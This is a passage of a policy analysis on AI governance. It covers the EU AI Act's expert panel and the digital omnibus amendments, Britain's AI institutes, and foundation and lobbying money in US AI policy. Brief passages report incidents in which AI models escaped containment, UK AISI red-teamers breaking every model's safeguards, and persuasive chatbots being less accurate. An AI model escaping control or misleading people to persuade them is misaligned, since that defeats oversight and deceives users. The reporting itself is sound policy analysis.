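The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allowed a broader panel, as experts could qualify through technical, scientific or sociotechnical knowledge, including of fundamental rights and equality. But the panel's tasks concern the most capable models, so it is not surprising that the Commission chose many people who test them. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

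The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". *Article 90* of the Act lets the panel issue one when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. If all 60 seats are filled, at least 31 members must agree. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to. With the support of a third of the panel, the member in charge of a task can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but the AI Office can refuse the request.

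In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which AI companies had lost control of models. Its members then supplied questions for the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment and what they had changed since. The panel is also planning work on "socio-technical risks", alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Supplying questions for official requests is closer to influence than most advisers get, but the companies' answers and the AI Office's response will show how much it mattered.

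The advisory forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants. It gives opinions when the Commission or the board of national representatives asks for them. The Commission must also consult it when preparing requests for standards (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). The organisations that run JTC 21 and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency have permanent seats.

Only 36 members of the AI Act's advisory forum represent registered nonprofits, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a seat itself. By ECNL's count, groups that promote rights and the public interest therefore make up a fifth of the forum. Universities also have seats, and the law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members, so industry's share cannot be inferred from this figure.

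Timing was a bigger problem. The Commission finished choosing members nine months after applications closed, too late for the forum to comment on guidelines for high-risk systems or on the 2026 amendments to the Act. In April, more than 35 organisations and researchers, including AlgorithmWatch and the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had complained about the delay in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

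In November the forum elected as co-chairs Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, for non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese software company Starkdata, for commercial ones. Lázaro Cabrera's election gave rights groups a leading position in the forum four months after they lost much of the argument over the amendments. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members discussed AI companions and AI agents, topics the AI Office had proposed.

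### What the digital omnibus changed

The Commission proposed those amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in May 2026, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It became law on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

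The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market can stay outside the rules for longer. A company that sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling it to new customers for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to release products before the deadline. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

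The coalition kept some of what it had won. The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for providers that use Article 6(3) to exempt themselves. EDRi points out that without registration, even regulators might not have known whom to ask for documents. Civil society groups fought the change, and the final law keeps registration, but providers no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. The law also keeps rights impact assessments, although deployers can now refer to parts of their data protection assessments instead of repeating them. That saves work if the two overlap, but an assessment of data security may not cover unfair treatment or a lack of ways to appeal.

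Other changes went further against the coalition. Equality bodies and similar authorities must now request documents under the Act through market regulators, though they keep any powers they have under other laws. Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not ensure a particular level. AI in machinery moved from the Act's main rules to machinery law after what EDRi describes as pressure from industry and the German government. The Commission must write matching safety requirements by August 2028. EDRi doubts that machinery law can deal with bias or worker monitoring.

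One amendment brings two aims of AI ethics research, measuring bias and protecting privacy, into conflict. A company usually needs to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, but EU law protects ethnicity as sensitive data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extends that permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary and under conditions such as deleting the data afterwards. Studies like Gender Shades called for better measurement of bias, but EDRi fears that using sensitive data will become a normal part of AI development. Companies may also collect the data and do little about the results, since the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

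After a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, legislators also used the omnibus to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. EDRi called the harms real and severe but objected to the rushed process and to wording that it thought could cover lawful adult content. The bans show that legislators were still willing to regulate a present harm that had become a public scandal.

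### The Commission's reasons and the critics' reply

The European Union gives practical reasons for the delay in the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were both late. Companies would have had to prepare for requirements without knowing how to meet them, at a higher cost than legislators had expected. According to the recitals, the changes would help "without reducing the level of protection".

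EDRi replies that the Commission should have provided guidance and resources instead of reopening the law. It says the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and did not carry out a robust impact assessment. It also fears the precedent, because if companies can get rules rewritten before they apply, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena" in which small rights groups have to defend the same clause repeatedly.

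The standards were late, as the Commission said, partly because JTC 21 spent a long time arguing over the meaning of "risk". Rights groups got the outcome they had hoped for, but the delay strengthened the case for postponing the rules. But the delay does not justify letting providers stop publishing their reasons for exempting themselves. That change saves them very little work, since they must still write the reasons down for regulators.

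National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies that the law is not a broad pause on regulation. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, on schedule. The delays therefore fell mainly on hiring, welfare, credit and policing, the uses that ethics researchers and rights groups had campaigned about, while the rules closest to AI safety researchers' concerns went ahead. General-purpose models have a finished code of practice and a single European regulator, whereas the high-risk rules depend on unfinished standards and authorities in 27 countries, so the difference in timing need not reflect a preference for one field over the other.

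The Commission has also proposed a separate omnibus for other digital laws, including the EU's data protection regulation. In July 2026, that proposal still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). EDRi expects it to loosen the limits on using personal data to develop AI.

### Advice from the Commission's own ethics group

On 16 November 2026 two bodies that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's chief scientific advisors, published a joint statement. The statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, recommends that the EU avoid compromising existing legislation and enforce the AI Act effectively despite "external pressures". The two groups would let low-risk uses develop quickly but require stronger tests and human oversight for high-risk, highly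 autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without depending on the companies that make it.

The statement combines the concerns of both fields. It calls safety and security "absolute prerequisites" and, like many AI safety researchers, asks for incident reports and lessons from near misses. It also asks for the protection of fundamental rights and democratic accountability. It came almost four months after the omnibus became law, too late to affect it, and the Commission is free to ignore the advice. The data protection proposal may be the first real test of whether the statement has any influence.

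The small Texas nonprofit DG Humana published an early response, *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). It notes that the Commission's news page called a joint statement by the two groups unusual, and asks whose "human agency" they mean to protect. In its hypothetical example, a housing clerk has forty minutes to check a computer's ranking of 200 applicants, or twelve seconds for each. The clerk can move any name but can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no say.

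## Britain's public and independent AI institutes

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Ministers have left most uses of AI to existing regulators, such as those for privacy and finance, and have relied on a few institutes for advice, research and testing. Since 2023 the government has dissolved its own data ethics body, pushed its national AI institute towards defence, and built a well-funded organisation that tests advanced models. Britain's best-known institute for research on AI's social harms is now small and outside government.

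| Body | Money | Staff | Legal powers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2018 to 2025) | £9 million to set it up (2017) | 32.9 full-time equivalents (March 2024) | None | Part of government, with an independent advisory board until September 2023 |
| Alan Turing Institute (since 2015) | £100 million over five years (2024) | About 440 (late 2024) | None | A charity, but the state is its main funder |
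| Ada Lovelace Institute (since 2018) | £5 million for its first five years (2018) | A few dozen (2024) | None | Funded mainly by the Nuffield Foundation, a charity |
| AI Security Institute (since 2023) | £240 million for 2026 to 2030, plus £120 million (October 2026) | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | None; companies share models voluntarily | Part of the science and technology department |

These sums cover different periods, but £240 million over four years is £60 million a year, three times the Turing's £20 million, even without the extra £120 million. The Turing also has income from other sources.

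### From a taskforce to a safety institute

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its early aims included building Britain's own AI capability and encouraging people to adopt reliable systems. Safety became its main purpose over the next few months, as warnings that AI could cause human extinction spread. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May. In June he chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had recently written a Financial Times essay urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI".

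On 7 September the group, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, named an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Its early recruits included the machine learning researchers Yarin Gal, from Oxford, and David Krueger, from Cambridge. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford cognitive scientist, led research on AI's effects on society.

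AI safety researchers gained influence in Britain much as Alondra Nelson and her colleagues had in Washington, by taking government jobs. The prime minister also wanted what they were offering. In evidence to a UK Parliament committee, the government acknowledged that the taskforce and the summit had made safety dominate its message, and said it wanted to give innovation equal emphasis.

The institute remains close to ministers. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and his fellow director Burnikell wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

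### The end of the data ethics centre

The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation closed on 9 September 2023, two days after the taskforce announced its own board. Minutes of the Centre's March board meeting (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023) list Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher, and Marion Oswald, a legal scholar who studies police use of algorithms, among those who attended. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was also a member but missed the meeting, so the board included industry as well as its critics.

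The government disbanded its data ethics advisory board without announcing it. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* noted that the board was originally set up to anticipate gaps in how Britain governed AI. The Record contrasted the closure with Sunak's interest in existential risk, and said he was neglecting uses of AI such as predicting welfare fraud and analysing sexual crime convictions.

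Ministers gave the more ordinary explanation that the members' fixed terms had ended and the centre would draw on a wider pool of experts, according to an answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023). The expired terms explain why those members left, but not why nobody replaced them. When an MP asked in March 2024 whether there would be a new board, the minister did not promise one, replying that the centre's staff worked with many experts, including former members, according to Parallel Parliament's *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024).

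Within a week, the government lost a standing board that advised it on AI in everyday use and gained one that advised it on the most powerful models. No evidence has emerged that ministers closed the first board to make room for the second.

In February 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name dropped "ethics" and added "adoption", but the remit stayed the same. In January 2025 the unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that its work would move into other teams, including the Government Digital Service and a unit promoting AI's economic opportunities.

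It is unclear how much of the unit's work continues. On 20 October 2025 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the unit's main areas were now "embedded" across the department, including in the Government Digital Service, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). The next day, in a reply about staffing also reprinted by Parallel Parliament, Murray said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the digital service. Both answers could be true if the work has been split up and mixed with other duties. But the government did not say how many people still do it, so Parliament cannot check how many of the 33 posts remain.

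One of the centre's proposals has outlasted both the board and the centre itself. Its 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decisions recommended that public bodies have a duty to disclose when algorithms play a significant part in decisions about people. The government published a standard form for these disclosures in 2021, and in February 2024 it told central departments they must use it. Departments were slow to publish entries, and the requirement is a policy that ministers could drop without a vote. The team behind it now works in the digital service, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

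### The Turing Institute's crisis

The Alan Turing Institute had done some of Britain's most influential work on AI ethics. In 2019 the government adopted a guide by David Leslie, who led its ethics research, as official advice on using AI in public services. Leslie's team also helped the Council of Europe design a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights. The institute's public policy programme, under the Oxford political scientist Helen Margetts, advised departments and regulators.

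In March 2024 the government announced a further £50 million for the Alan Turing Institute over five years, doubling its total to £100 million, in *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*. The same month, more than 180 staff signed a letter about the lack of women in senior scientific posts, after the institute appointed four men. In April, independent reviewers found clear value in its research but called its governance a "hindrance", as Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported.

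Managers then began to concentrate the institute's work on fewer projects. In December 2024, 93 employees, about a fifth of the staff, signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership. According to AcademicJobs, a careers website, the reorganisation affected up to 140 staff, and the institute closed or transferred about a quarter of its projects. These included work on online safety, housing and health inequality.

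Government pressure made the crisis at the Alan Turing Institute worse. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, demanded that the institute focus on defence and national security, and suggested that its funding might depend on this. The institute agreed in August to "step up" such work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). Staff had also complained to the Charity Commission about governance and internal culture. The regulator opened a compliance case, Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported. The chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September after a warning that the institute was at risk of collapse, according to the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*.

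Kyle lost the technology post in a reshuffle the same month, but the change of direction went ahead. In October the institute announced a programme weighted towards defence and resilience and appointed a former air commodore to advise its board, according to Briefly's *Turing Institute Chief Scientist takes acting CEO role*. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* noted that the chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's British business, left in spring 2026 to chair the competition regulator.

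In April 2026 the public research funder UKRI published the findings of another review. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found scientific excellence at the institute, but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core".

Ministers were not to blame for all of the institute's problems. Reviewers had found serious faults in its governance a year before Kyle's letter, and its employees had lost confidence in its managers. But poor governance is not in itself a reason to choose defence over health or public services. That was a political choice, and the 2026 review gives it little independent support, because the review came from a government-funded body after ministers had made their wishes clear.

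George Williamson, who became the Turing's chief executive in 2026, previously ran the government unit that builds devices for the intelligence agencies. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said "national resilience" would be the main focus, including protecting critical systems and detecting foreign disinformation. He also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages that some people in the industry put on human extinction. So the Turing's ethics researchers lost out to national security rather than to people worried about existential risk.

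Their programme no longer has a clear place among the institute's priorities, and UKRI's main recommendations mention neither ethics nor public policy. Some related research has continued as security work at the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which has studied how police and intelligence agencies use AI. Oswald, from the old data ethics board, has contributed to that work. A researcher there can ask hard questions about surveillance, but would have more trouble finding support for a study of welfare or housing software.

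On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* reported that a follow-up review had found "positive progress". The institute has survived, with a narrower purpose than it had in 2023.

### How the Ada Lovelace Institute gained standing

The Ada Lovelace Institute's core funding comes from the Nuffield Foundation's endowment, so ministers cannot threaten it. They also have no obligation to listen to the institute, which has earned attention mostly by producing work that officials, journalists and members of Parliament can use.

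Its surveys of public attitudes are the best example. In 2023 it and the Turing published a survey of about 4,000 people in Britain on 17 uses of AI, such as cancer detection and facial recognition. People judged each use separately and often saw both benefits and risks. In the next survey, published in 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62%. Respondents could agree with this without giving anything up, so the answers do not show how they would weigh regulation against cheaper or faster services. But the surveys made it harder for ministers to claim that the public wanted AI with as few rules as possible.

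The institute also commissions legal work. In 2023 it asked the law firm AWO to work through hypothetical cases in which AI harmed someone, in areas such as employment and public benefits. The lawyers found that people would often struggle to discover what had happened or get redress. This was a useful test of the government's policy, because ministers were arguing that existing regulators and laws could mostly deal with AI. A worked example of a person with no practical remedy is harder to dismiss than a general complaint about gaps in the law.

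Institute staff have given evidence to committees in both Houses, and parliamentarians quote their research. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords cited the institute's view that government policy was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker already wanted AI legislation, so the quotation is evidence of the institute's reputation but doesn't show that its research changed the speaker's mind.

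The institute's clearest success in getting a proposal adopted came before the 2023 warnings. In February 2022 the NHS in England agreed to trial an algorithmic impact assessment that the institute had designed for researchers and companies seeking access to NHS medical images. The agreement covered a pilot in one programme and did not set a general rule.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's influence on later policy is harder to isolate. In 2022 a legal review it commissioned from the barrister Matthew Ryder called for a comprehensive law on biometric technologies, including facial recognition. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a legal framework for police use of these technologies. But a Lords committee and several campaign groups had also asked for clearer rules, and the Court of Appeal had found fault with the existing ones in 2020. In 2025 Parliament also passed the Data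 (Use and Access) Act, which loosened restrictions on fully automated decisions despite the institute's objections.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also influences policy through people who have left it. Carly Kind, its former director, became Australia's privacy commissioner in 2024, a post with enforcement powers that no British AI institute has.

### What the security institute tests, and on whose terms

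The strongest argument for the government's choice is that hardly anyone else could do this work. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires scientists, secure facilities, access to the model before its release and sometimes classified information. If the state cannot do it, the public has to rely largely on the companies' own tests.

By July 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the main developers, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). Its first Frontier AI Trends Report found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, when a model first completed an expert-level task. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, according to DIGIT's summary of the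 report. Models have since gone well beyond those levels, which makes the early measurements look more useful.

Testing has also helped companies fix flaws in their systems. The institute's researchers got past the safeguards of every system they examined, but one of the newer models took them hours to break, while an earlier one had taken minutes. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. More recently, the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. This matters because nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

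The UK AI Security Institute's access to new models depends on the companies' goodwill. In 2024 a committee of MPs was worried by reports that developers had not given the institute some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. In September 2026 Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time, releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Access resumed after 17 days, but the institute had no power to restore it.

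After Labour won the 2024 election, the government said it would put the security institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It has not yet done so. Ministers made the same promise to the data ethics centre in 2018 and never kept it. Although the two bodies differ greatly in money and prestige, neither got a basis in law, so a future government could close the institute about as easily as its predecessors closed the centre.

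### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

This was a change, because a year earlier the institute had published tests of bias alongside its work on weapons and hacking. In one test, researchers asked a language model for career advice for young people with the same interests, and it suggested becoming a diplomat far more often for those with wealthy parents. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope, leaving many harms to people and society unaddressed. Supporters of faster adoption also objected. The Center for Data Innovation's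 *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) argued that ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice instead of focusing further on a narrow set of risks.

The institute still studies some social questions. Its researchers published a study in Science of how chatbots change political opinions, based on conversations with nearly 77,000 people. They found that the methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The institute has also surveyed people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. The gap in its work is therefore mostly in discrimination and the effects of particular products on workers, tenants, patients and benefit claimants.

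The government says regulators should deal with those. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of ...", in an answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There is a good sociotechnical argument for this. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself argued in 2024 that testing a model in isolation cannot establish whether the products built on it are safe.

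Britain has one good example of a public body examining AI for bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited companies that sell AI recruitment tools and published its findings in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. The auditors made almost 300 recommendations. However, the companies had agreed to the audits, and the regulator has many duties besides examining AI.

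Point-of-use regulation divides the work between the security institute and regulators, which is reasonable only if both are funded. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had a budget of about £17 million in 2023–24 to cover every kind of discrimination in Britain, less than a third of what the security institute will receive each year. The MPs who had worried about access to models in 2024 also worried that regulators had too few resources to hold large AI developers to account.

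So far the extra money has gone to security. In October 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during tests, the government announced the additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats. Narayan said Britain had to stay ahead of threats "from cyberattacks to biological risks", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

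Parliament may yet widen the agenda. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models or halt their release and poor routes to redress. The MPs also want a framework of digital rights with protections and remedies, which is close to what AI ethics researchers have asked for. The Ada Lovelace Institute and many safety researchers had called for stronger legal powers over models two years earlier, so the committee's support for such powers cannot be credited to either group alone. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government still struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

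## Foundation grants, policy fellowships and company lobbying

Most of the money for testing advanced AI in Britain comes from the state, while in Washington private foundations were the first to provide funding. By 2023, one foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI was paying for staff in Congress and federal agencies. AI ethics researchers complained that this money was diverting policy from present harms. Meanwhile, technology companies were hiring more lobbyists than groups focused on either AI ethics or catastrophic risks could.

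### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a report on the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people with expertise in AI or biotechnology and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries. Horizon's first funder was Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is close to the effective altruism movement and has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival.

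Open Philanthropy (2022) announced $2,869,940 for a first group of 15 fellows and named each fellow and host. Only five went into government, two to the Senate and one each to the Pentagon, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency. The rest joined think tanks and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose European office later fought to keep discrimination covered in the EU's code of practice. By October 2023, the three senators running the AI Insight Forums with Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

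Fortune (2023) summarised Politico's report as evidence that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. That was an exaggeration, since the fellows' names were on public websites. Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million. Another $17.4 million came through three charities that pass on donations and need not name the donors. Open Philanthropy has used one of the three for its own grants, so its share may be larger than the filings show. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's current budget came from Open Philanthropy.

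Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the AI Bill of Rights, said Congress tends to deal with a technology once and then move on, so he worried that time spent on speculative dangers would be lost. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies how AI harms marginalised people, expected the network to push for licences that only the largest companies could easily obtain.

Others objected to conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and the head of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

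Stretton's description fits badly, because Open Philanthropy is not an AI company and its grant to OpenAI gave it no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that rules for frontier models would cost the leading companies most, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licences. Zwetsloot said Horizon neither screened applicants for their views on long-term risk nor sent fellows to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy had said in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also promised ideological diversity. Even without screening, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy would probably attract people with those interests.

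The fellows' effect on policy is much harder to establish. Open Philanthropy expected them to help draft legislation, and photographs show at least two of them inside the first Insight Forum. Senators' offices told Politico that the senators made their own decisions, but they would have said so whether or not it was true. The forums and the roadmap show little sign that the fellows steered the Senate towards existential risk, and Congress never passed a licensing law.

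The evidence of influence is stronger for RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that RAND played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's executive order that October. RAND says its funders do not influence its analysis. If Politico was right, the grants helped safety researchers shape an important policy that did not last.

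The fellowships may matter more in the long run. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, says every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Suspicion of the network has also spread to the right. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticised Horizon and Open Philanthropy's grants to journalists.

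Technology companies fund congressional fellows too. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund six fellows who worked on AI in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, a nonprofit, ran the programme.

### Comparing the foundations' budgets

Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico in 2023 that money for AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of people worried about catastrophe. Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with effective altruism, replied that billions of dollars had gone into "DEI-style" politics, but that figure includes diversity work of every kind and gives little indication of how much went to AI policy.

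Safety funding has since grown enormously. The first three rows of the table come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The fourth is the sum of estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants. The last two are pledges by foundations that mostly support work on rights, democracy and jobs.

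| Funder | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security, and building up the field |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | The same |
| Other AI safety funders | 2025 | About $150 million | Mostly AI safety; some money may appear twice |
| Ten foundations, with Vice President Harris | Announced November 2023 | Over $200 million | Democracy, rights, workers, transparency and AI in the public interest |
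| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | Announced October 2025, for five years | $500 million | Democracy, education, culture, work and security |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But that ratio is a poor measure of policy influence. Much of Coefficient Giving's money pays for laboratory research, which needs expensive computers and staff. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier joined Britain's AI Safety Institute. Humanity AI's pledge also covers areas such as schools and the arts, and those grants may do nothing for a sociologist who studies hiring software.

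The figures also cover different periods. Coefficient Giving counts a grant when it commits the money, so a three-year, $68 million renewal for the research group Epoch AI counts entirely toward one year's total. The foundations that Harris praised in London in 2023 set no common deadline. Six of them later joined Humanity AI, so adding the two pledges could count some money twice. Humanity AI planned for its shared fund to start making grants in 2026, and its $500 million remains partly a pledge until the foundations pay it out in full. Even a single funder's total for one year is uncertain. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $400 million, $49 million more than Coefficient Giving's own figure.

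Funders also do not divide neatly into two camps. The Packard Foundation joined both pledges in the table. But it also gave $75,000 to Horizon in 2024 and, according to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for meetings of scientists on AI risk. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million to safety and related work in 2026, so part of the field's income now depends on the value of a company it studies.

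In Europe, a group of foundations set up the European AI & Society Fund in 2020 to support civil society groups, including EDRi during its campaign on the AI Act. Its grants total millions of euros rather than hundreds of millions, but they mostly pay for policy work and campaigning, so each euro probably influences legislation more than a euro spent on laboratory research.

### Lobbyists, trips and elections

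Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger AI rules. They found 1,332 people lobbying on these issues in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, more than a quarter of that year's federal lobbyists.

A lobbyist may work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82%. The US Chamber of Commerce alone had 91 lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. Unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the other 1,094 pairings, and a university's lobbyist may only have been asking for research money. An earlier Public Citizen count, with a slightly different method, put industry's share at 85% in 2023,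 when both sides had far fewer lobbyists.

Tanglis and O'Grady say this surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their data cannot show that. They count a hospital association's lobbyist even if AI was only one of many issues that person lobbied on, and their data don't include what lobbyists asked for. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law before the surge began.

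Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that AI companies were spending more each quarter but still much less than the technology giants. Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025 were more than ten times what Meta spent on lobbying. But American foundations generally may not earmark grants for lobbying, whereas a company can spend its whole lobbying budget on people who ask legislators for specific clauses.

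Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argues that AI ethics and safety researchers quarrel while companies lobby against rules that both groups would like. Its examples include IBM, which had around ten full-time lobbyists on AI. The argument is fair when both groups want the same rule, such as independent testing, but it does not help them choose between their priorities when a legislator has time for only one bill.

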